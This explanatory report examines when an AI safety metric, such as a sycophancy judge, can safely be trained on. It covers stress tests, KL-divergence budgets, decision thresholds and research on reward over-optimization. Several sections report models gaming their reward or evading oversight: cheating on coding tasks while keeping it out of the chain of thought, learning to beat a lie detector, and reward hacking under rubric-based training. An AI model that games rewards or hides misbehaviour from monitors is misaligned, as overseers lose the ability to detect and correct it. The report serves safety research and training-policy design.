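# Deciding from stress tests whether a safety metric can be trained on

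## What is decided when a safety metric is certified for training?

A safety metric is a number used to measure how safely an AI model behaves, such as how often it deceives people or how harmless its answers are. Developers use these metrics to evaluate finished models. They also train on them, which means adjusting a model's internal parameters (its weights) until its outputs score better.

Training is the riskier use of a safety metric because any metric only approximates the property it stands for, and training moves the model towards whatever raises the score, even if the property doesn't improve or gets worse. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer can look for the problem before it does damage by deliberately optimizing a model against the metric in an experiment and checking the results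 with a slower, more trusted measurement. Someone then has to decide whether to allow the metric in real training. That decision can be wrong in two ways, which are rarely equally harmful.

### A sycophancy score as the example

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a developer has built a judge, a language model that reads a user's question and the chatbot's reply and scores the reply from 0 to 100. A high score means that the reply does not flatter the user or give in to the user's mistakes. A colleague proposes training the chatbot on this score, which makes the score the metric under test, or proxy.

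The developer also pays experts who know the right answers to read replies and label each one as sycophantic or not. These labels are the gold measurement. They cost far more than the judge's scores and never enter the training signal. "Gold" means only that the developer trusts them more than the metric. They can still be wrong, because experts get tired and disagree with each other.

A stress test deliberately optimizes the chatbot against the judge while experts label the results. The version that needs the fewest resources leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. For each question, the chatbot writes n replies, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n. The developer repeats it with larger and larger n and sends each round's winners to the experts. The judge's average score can only go up as n grows, so only the expert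 labels can show whether the replies are getting better. The labels might improve at first, as selection removes replies that cave in to the user, and then get worse, because the highest-scoring replies contradict users who were right. Over-optimization is the regime in which the metric keeps rising while the gold measurement falls, and the gold peak is the point just before the fall.

To locate that point, the developer needs a measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard the test has pushed. The number of candidates works for best-of-n and the number of steps works for ordinary training, but one can't be converted into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works for both. For each reply from the optimized model, the developer divides its probability under the optimized model by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average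 of these logarithms over the optimized model's replies. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For any reply that the chatbot might give to a question, let u be the fraction of possible replies that score lower. For an ordinary reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, the density at u is n·u^(n−1), since any of the n candidates could be the best and the other n−1 must all score lower. This density is the factor by which selection makes the reply more likely. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the density averages log n − (n−1)/n.

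The formula gives about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000, so nearly sixteen times as many candidates produce less than twice the pressure. At 3.2 nats, selection makes the winning replies about 24 times as likely as they were before, on a geometric average.

The derivation assumes that no two replies tie. If the judge gives only five grades, and a fifth of all replies get the top one, the pressure cannot exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, however many candidates the chatbot writes. A developer who then records 5.9 nats because n was 1,000 greatly overstates how severely the judge was tested. KL divergence also measures only how far a model has moved, and two methods can move it equally far in different directions. A best-of-n test therefore only partly tests how the judge would hold up under reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and a reward signal strengthens the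 ones that score well.

### Three possible decisions

The developer compares the judge's scores with the expert labels, then decides whether to let the training team use the judge freely, let them use it within limits, or reserve it for evaluation.

Free use makes sense only if the expert labels show no decline at any pressure the real training could reach. Limited use normally comes with an optimization budget, the most pressure the team may apply. The developer sets this budget before training starts and below the estimated gold peak, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. The developer may also schedule gold checkpoints, at which experts label fresh replies during the run. If the developer reserves the judge, no training run ever receives its scores, so it can still test the chatbot independently of training.

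A certificate is a decision to allow training on a safety metric and the conditions under which that decision holds. A certificate is false if optimizing the metric does harm, and a refusal is false if the team could have trained on the metric safely.

A developer could use several rules to decide from stress-test results whether to train on a metric. It could locate the gold peak and permit training only below it. It could require a minimum level of agreement between the metric and the gold measurement on a fixed set of outputs before training begins. If the metric's error can be bounded mathematically, the developer might use the bound to set the stopping point. It could cap the pressure at a budget approved in advance, whatever happens later in the run. It could also use gold checkpoints and end the run when the scores from expert labels start to fall. Or it could rely on an uncertainty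 signal that needs no new labels, such as disagreement among several differently trained judges.

### What a reserved metric is good for

A developer who keeps a metric out of training gives up a training signal, so doing this needs to have some benefit. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training models with automated checks of their behaviour, recounts an example by Matt MacDermott that quantifies the benefit. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce aligned models, whose aims match what the developer intends, and 90% produce misaligned ones. An alignment test classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time. The test is also easy to circumvent, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with slightly different weights that passes.

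Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training and tries 1,000 ideas, each producing one model. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned models. A model that passes is aligned with probability 90/180, or 50%, and a model that fails is aligned with probability 10/820, or about 1%. Suppose instead that the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training then changes the misaligned models that would have failed into similar misaligned models that pass. Nearly all 1,000 models pass and about 100 of them are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned stays near the initial 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% after a pass depends on a judgment about what training would probably do, since nobody can be sure which path it takes once the objective changes.

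To get the 50%, the developer has to discard most of the models it trains. Only 18% pass, so it trains between five and six for each one it keeps.

Choosing among finished models is also a kind of optimization, but it is less exposed to Goodhart's law, partly because it applies little pressure. If 18% of models pass, keeping only those shifts the distribution of models by log(1/0.18), about 1.7 nats, however many models are tried. Training on the test has no such limit. Actual development falls between the two, because teams use earlier test scores to choose what to try next and often seek the highest score they can get when a bare pass would do. MacDermott grants this but points out that in ordinary machine learning, the overfitting from such choices is far milder than overfitting to training data.

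He also concedes that a reserved test may help very little. If only 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to about 2%. Several weak tests could do better than one, provided that their errors are unrelated. In the original example, 50% of the models that pass one test are aligned, and adding a second test of the same quality would raise this to 90% among models that pass both. The training ideas also have to differ. If they all come from people with the same blind spots, they may succeed or fail together, and each failed model should then make the developer less confident in the remaining ideas.

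It is still better to train on some proxies, and Bayes' rule shows when. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test times a likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a passing model has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test changes both numbers. The ratio may drop to 1, so that passing is no longer evidence of alignment, but training may also align some models that would otherwise have been misaligned. If the share of aligned models rises from 10% to 60%, the developer does better than by reserving the test, and doesn't have to discard any models. The break-even share is 50%, the same as among models that pass the reserved test.

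That is a large improvement to expect from a test that is easy to circumvent, and on MacDermott's assumptions it looks unlikely. It looks more plausible if the developer applies the proxy early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. A developer that can afford only one training run has a further reason to consider doing so, because it may have to keep a model that fails.

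*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects experiments with mixed results. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor looked for cheating in its chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning. The research organisation FAR trained models with a lie detector that reads their internal activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models under reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. A language model filled in the details of the FAR set-up for the essay, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, FAR's result supports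 limited use of a metric in training better than either extreme, since both a better metric and a tighter limit on KL divergence changed the outcome.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* ends up favouring training on some proxies and holding the rest in reserve. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda on one way to do this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The developer trains against a frozen probe, then fits a new one for evaluation. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps during training, which could teach the model to have no readable representations at all. In the sycophancy example, the developer could train on the judge and hold back a different test of the same habit. The held-back test gives less protection if it shares the judge's errors. A second judge that uses the same language model with a reworded prompt probably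 shares most of them.

### The cost of each mistake

How sure must the developer be before it certifies? Let p be the probability, in light of the stress test, that training on the metric will do harm. A false certificate costs L_false certificate. In the example, that is the cost of releasing a chatbot whose sycophancy has become worse in ways the judge cannot detect. A false refusal costs L_refusal, the improvement that the developer could have had and did not get. If correct decisions cost nothing, certifying has an expected loss of p × L_false certificate, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_refusal. Certifying is the better choice only if

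p < L_refusal / (L_refusal + L_false certificate)

If a false certificate and a false refusal are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false certificate is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The 50 to 1 ratio is only an illustration, and a developer has to argue for its own. But any ratio of that order requires a lot of evidence, since it takes roughly 150 independent runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below 2%.

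A small optimization budget lowers the risk p, as intended, but it also shrinks the gain, which makes the threshold stricter. Suppose a cautious budget captures a fifth of the improvement while the harm from a false certificate stays the same. The ratio of harm to gain is then 250 to 1, and the threshold falls to 0.4%. Tightening the budget strengthens the case for a certificate only if the risk, or the size of the harm, falls faster than the gain.

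The other concerns what successful training uses up. Even when training on the judge works, the judge loses most of its value as an exam. Call that loss c. Certifying then costs c when all goes well, and the condition becomes

p < (L_refusal − c) / (L_refusal − c + L_false certificate)

If the lost exam is worth half of the gain from training, a 2% threshold falls to 1%. If it is worth more than the gain, no value of p satisfies the condition, so the developer should refuse without running a stress test.

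*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen, who worries that developers start from the opposite presumption. He expects laboratories to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under the threshold, he is right whenever false certificates are the worse mistake, because a lack of evidence for harm falls far short of establishing a 98% probability of safety. Nanda, who is worried about false refusals, replies that there are many kinds of internal measurement with different weaknesses, and that banning them all would rest on untested assumptions.

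### A refusal made by policy

Chain of thought is the signal that a major laboratory has most openly refused to train on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It is worded as a recommendation, but the practice is older. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a standing policy against grading chains of thought directly, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks aligned may learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. Monitors that read the reasoning would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

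OpenAI gives no numbers, but its argument matches the case in which c exceeds the gain. Readable reasoning helps to detect many kinds of misbehaviour, during training and after release, so losing it to reduce one kind is not worthwhile. A blanket rule will produce some false refusals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces the abstract of a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, who sorted rewards on the chain of thought by how they relate to the reward on the final answer. Rewards that conflicted with it made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Their framework predicts that unrelated rewards do no damage and that rewards that point the same way bring an improvement. A developer could in principle certify those cases one by one, but a flat prohibition is easier to state and audit, and it does not depend on anyone sorting the reward correctly.

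Even a flat prohibition needs enforcement. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought in training, but it found, using a new automated system, that graders had seen them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it still expects that enough of this training pressure would damage monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

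Anthropic has had the same trouble as OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. These accidents are weak evidence about how much training pressure a chain of thought can withstand, since they weren't designed to test it. They are better evidence that a developer who wants to keep a metric in reserve has to check which text its graders receive in each run.

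### The missing standard

No laboratory, regulator or standards body seems to have published a rule for when stress test results permit training on a metric. The closest existing practice is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case concerns a whole system at the point of deployment, and a metric that is sound as part of that argument can still fail once a training run optimizes it.

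OpenAI moves the argument earlier. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces a list of headings from the guidelines, which includes worst-case stress tests under the measurement of alignment. Those tests examine how a model behaves, while the stress test in the sycophancy example examines the judge. A model can do well on the first kind of test even if its judge would do badly on the second.

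Later OpenAI documents keep the same focus. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides alignment measurement into fixed evaluations, monitoring in training and deployment, and adversarial audits. All of these could supply gold measurements for a certificate.

Proposals for industry-wide standards concentrate on capabilities. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports a plan by OpenAI's leaders that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The criteria for crossing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The plan does not specify how the requirements would be enforced. If such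 a standard came into force, it would give every laboratory a reason to keep chains of thought out of training, even if it had no rules on certifying metrics. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

Feakins and colleagues' definition would apply to metrics if the metric replaced the system and the context became a particular model, training method and optimization budget. Deciding what counts as "defensible" is the hard part. For the sycophancy judge, someone would have to settle how many stress tests are enough, how much pressure they must apply, and how far the expert labels may fall before the judge fails certification.

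## Where does gold performance peak as a metric is optimized?

The most direct rule for certifying a metric is to find where gold performance peaks and allow training only up to some point short of that peak. This requires measuring gold performance at many levels of optimization pressure. Human labels make these measurements expensive, because people must label many outputs at each level to detect small changes in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of human labelers. Later researchers have largely kept this design, along with its weaknesses.

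### A large reward model in place of human judges

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers until it tends to give the higher number to the answer that people prefer, and then use its scores to train other models. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. The small models were the metrics under test, and the large model provided the gold measurement, which now required only computing time.

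They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the small reward models, both by best-of-n and by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 candidate answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Given 100 candidates, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest. The small model's score for its top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single questions and form a smooth curve only when averaged over many. The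 large reward model that produces the gold scores also rated the pothole answer above the sponge, so the gold scores themselves contain clear mistakes.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues express optimization pressure as d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, they found that the gold gain R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

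The coefficient α sets how fast gold performance improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method, so a developer has to fit them separately for each combination.

Random noise in the metric can't produce the fall by itself. Suppose the metric equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting outputs with high metric scores then selects partly for high noise, so each point gained on the metric brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold, or half a point if the variances are equal. Gold rises more slowly than the metric but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model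 keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The best-of-n formula has better evidence than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that it predicted the new results well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start of training. A variant with log(1 + d) avoids that problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

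### Locating the peak

Gold peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β)

and the gold gain there is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

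The gold gain at that point is β·d*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning formula, gold performance peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold gain there is about 1.79. Beyond the peak, gold performance declines slowly and returns to the starting model's level only at about 148 nats.

The estimated peak is very sensitive to errors in α/β because it depends on that ratio exponentially. If the developer's estimate of α/β is 10% too high, 2.75 instead of 2.5, the estimated peak moves from 20 nats to about 33. In the best-of-n formula, the same error would move the peak by only 21%. The sensitivity is greater for better metrics, because a small percentage error in α/β produces a percentage error in the peak's KL that is about 2α/β times as large. That factor is 5 in the example and would be 8 for a better metric with a ratio of 4.

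The table shows how much harm misestimating the peak does. It assumes that the true values are α = 1 and β = 0.4, and that the developer trains to the estimated peak with no safety margin.

| Error in estimated α/β | Estimated peak (nats) | True gold gain there |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 7.4 | 1.63 |
| −10% | 12 | 1.75 |
| none | 20 | 1.79 |
| +10% | 33 | 1.73 |
| +20% | 55 | 1.48 |
| +30% | 90 | 0.95 |
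| +40% | 148 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its top, so misestimating the ratio by 10% in either direction loses less than 4% of the gain, even though it moves the estimated peak a long way. For larger errors, overestimating is worse. Underestimating the ratio by 20% loses 9% of the gain, overestimating it by 20% loses 18%, and overestimating it by 40% loses all of it. This is a good reason to keep a safety margin below the estimated peak, even for a developer who considers false certificates and false refusals equally bad.

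### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had later and higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer could in principle test several small versions of a metric and predict the peak for a larger one, though the exponential in the formula for the peak would magnify any error in the trend.

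More training data for the reward model also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later found that the highest achievable gold gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which limits how much optimization more data can justify.

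The size of the model being trained (the policy) mattered little when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between metric and gold was almost the same. This is weak evidence because they compared only two sizes, and a recent experiment suggests otherwise.

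Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models of four sizes against language models that judge which of two stories is better. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter model, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and near the end of the 460 training steps for the two smallest. In one 4-billion-parameter run, the gold rating fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the model at its peak in about 85% of comparisons. When the judge gave its verdict straight away, larger story-writing models simply reached higher gold ratings.

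The two findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step, and a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, however, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps. Raychev and colleagues have KL figures but consider them too heavily processed to support a quantitative conclusion. Until someone settles the question, a developer can't assume that a peak found on a small policy, particularly one counted in steps, also holds for a large one.

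Many developers add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. At any given distance, it raised the metric score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. However, Lambert states in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings, so the disagreement remains open. If Gao and colleagues are right, a certificate can cap the KL divergence and leave the choice of penalty to the training team.

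The cap has to come from a test of the same optimization method. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to over-optimize. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so its KL grows faster, roughly with the square of the number of steps. A peak at 6 nats under best-of-n is therefore weak evidence of where the peak lies under reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the metric's own score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

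Retraining the reward model partway through should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a run into k equal stretches and training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the gold gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), which peaks at k times the original d. In the worked example, retraining once, halfway through, would move the peak from 20 nats to about 80 and double the gain. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stretches become very short.

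### Direct alignment

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model without a separate reward model, by making it more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair of a fixed dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. Their gold measurement was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one.

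With all three algorithms, gold performance followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Under a weak constraint, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the dataset and then got worse, long before they had seen any example twice. Over-optimization can therefore happen without repeated queries to a flawed reward model. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest hardly deteriorated at all under IPO. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, and a larger policy may be a better one.

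The position of the peak is less certain than its existence. Rafailov and colleagues scored each model on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

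### Rubric-based rewards

By 2026, researchers had found the same pattern in a newer kind of metric, the rubric score. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as whether it states the right age range for a childhood injury. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate benchmark and had two judges grade the answers. One was the cheap judge that supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger judge, costing 20 times as much, that served as the gold measurement.

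On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold performance peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the metric rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science task, gold performance peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 21.5 points, to about 46%, by step 600. In the last 200 steps, the metric averaged 98% and 95% on the two runs' training prompts, so both runs would have looked successful to a developer who watched only the reward.

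Smaller models followed the same course. The table compares the highest gold score (in %) with the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Parameters | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

These falls look slightly larger than they are, because each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy readings. That could explain a noticeable part of a three-point fall on the medical task, but not a fall of more than 20 points in science. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so nobody knows how much the peak would move if the researchers repeated the runs.

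The answers suggest that the decline in the gold score was real and not an error by the gold judge. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science task every one ran to the length limit. Judge error could have caused the decline only if it changed as the answers changed because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down without changing its shape.

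Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy called rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the fall in science shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points, and the late average on the medical task rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peaks rose by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science, and the science peak came at about the same step. Dropout therefore reduces the loss from training past the peak, but it gives a developer little reason to approve a larger optimization budget.

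### What the curves cannot show

In nearly all of these experiments, the gold measurement is another model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their curves don't measure any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The design may also make the metric look better than it is, because their small reward models learned from the gold model's labels and count as accurate when they copy its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues also use a model as the gold judge. It agrees with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but no one has checked how well it agrees with readers on stories by heavily optimized models.

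Other gold measurements reduce the problem without removing it. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This test would not reveal errors that affect the whole dataset. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud and colleagues, uses the unanimous judgment of three leading models from different companies as its reference. Each model scores between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with each other.

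Gold performance also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among finished outputs, such as best-of-n. Depending on the conditions, gold can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and recover later. For instance, a metric that is always exactly 10 points too high still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n never over-optimizes it. Fitting either of the 2022 formulas with positive α and β produces a peak whatever the data look like, so a developer should check that gold rises and then falls before reading a budget off the fitted curve. Even then, the curve shows an average, which can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common.

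An estimate of the peak is least reliable when the stress test never reached the peak. Suppose the true curve is the worked example, which peaks at 20 nats, and the developer measures gold only at 1, 4 and 9 nats, finding gains of 1.00, 1.45 and 1.68. A quadratic, d(1.14 − 0.195d), comes within 0.06 of all three, which is about the standard error of an average over 300 outputs, but it puts the peak at 8.5 nats. The developer would then set a needlessly small budget. Now suppose the quadratic is the true curve and the developer fits the logarithmic formula to measurements at the same three levels of pressure. The fit looks just as good but puts the peak at about 22 nats, where more than a third of the best possible gain has already been lost.

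A stress test can avoid this error because nobody intends to release the model it produces. The developer can keep optimizing until gold performance has clearly fallen, then locate the peak from measurements on both sides of it. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and they expect that their curves may not hold for more capable models that can.

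## How closely must the metric and the gold measurement agree?

Locating a gold peak means optimizing a model past the point where further optimization does harm, and paying for gold labels along the way. It is cheaper to check the metric before any optimization. The developer scores a few hundred outputs from the starting model with both the metric and the gold measurement, and approves the metric if the correlation between the two scores is at least some threshold r. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

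### When both scores are normal

The rule is easiest to defend when the two scores are jointly normal, as in the earlier example of a metric that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average,

gold = r × metric + √(1 − r²) × noise

Choosing the best of n outputs by the metric leaves the average noise at zero, so the expected gold gain is r times the expected maximum of n standard normal values. For n = 1,000 that maximum is about 3.24, so a metric with r = 0.5 gives a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations. For the same metric, the gain is about 0.8 when n = 10 and about 2.4 when n = 1,000,000.

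The gain never reverses in this case, so any positive correlation makes the metric safe to optimize, and the threshold only determines whether the gain is worth the effort. A developer who wants at least one standard deviation of improvement from 1,000 candidates needs r ≥ 0.31. A correlation threshold can't protect against harm, because it can't rule out metrics that depart from the normal pattern.

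### Heavy-tailed errors

One departure is in how often the metric makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When the sum of a light-tailed quantity and a heavy-tailed one is very large, it is nearly always because the heavy-tailed one is very large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the metric score as the gold score plus an error. It proves that if the error is independent of the gold score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold score of outputs above a metric threshold returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises.

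A high correlation doesn't prevent this. If the gold score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric's error has a standard deviation of a third, the correlation between metric and gold is 0.95 whatever the shape of the error. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

| Metric score above | Average gold, normal error | Average gold, heavy-tailed error |
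|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.3 |

The two metrics look much alike at a threshold of 3, which about one output in 400 exceeds, but the heavy-tailed metric has lost most of its value at 5. A few hundred labelled outputs would rarely include one above 5.

A cap on KL divergence may not help either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the metric's scores are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. A model that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 15, or about 17 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Its gold score hardly changes, because 99.9% of its outputs are the same as before. The proof doesn't show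 that training would find such a model, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together.

By contrast, they found that if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold score without limit, provided that gold has no upper limit. The sycophancy judge's scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since they stop at 100.

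Independence is the harder condition to meet. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the gold average and has a normal error, with a standard deviation of 2, for all the others. Its correlation with gold is 0.52, close to the value in the opening example. But nearly all its highest scores go to middling outputs with lucky errors. Among the top-scoring 0.1%, gold averages only about 0.4 standard deviations, against 1.7 for a jointly normal metric with the same correlation. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as zero. With the distributions they specify it is 1, which is still a poor return for unlimited optimization.)

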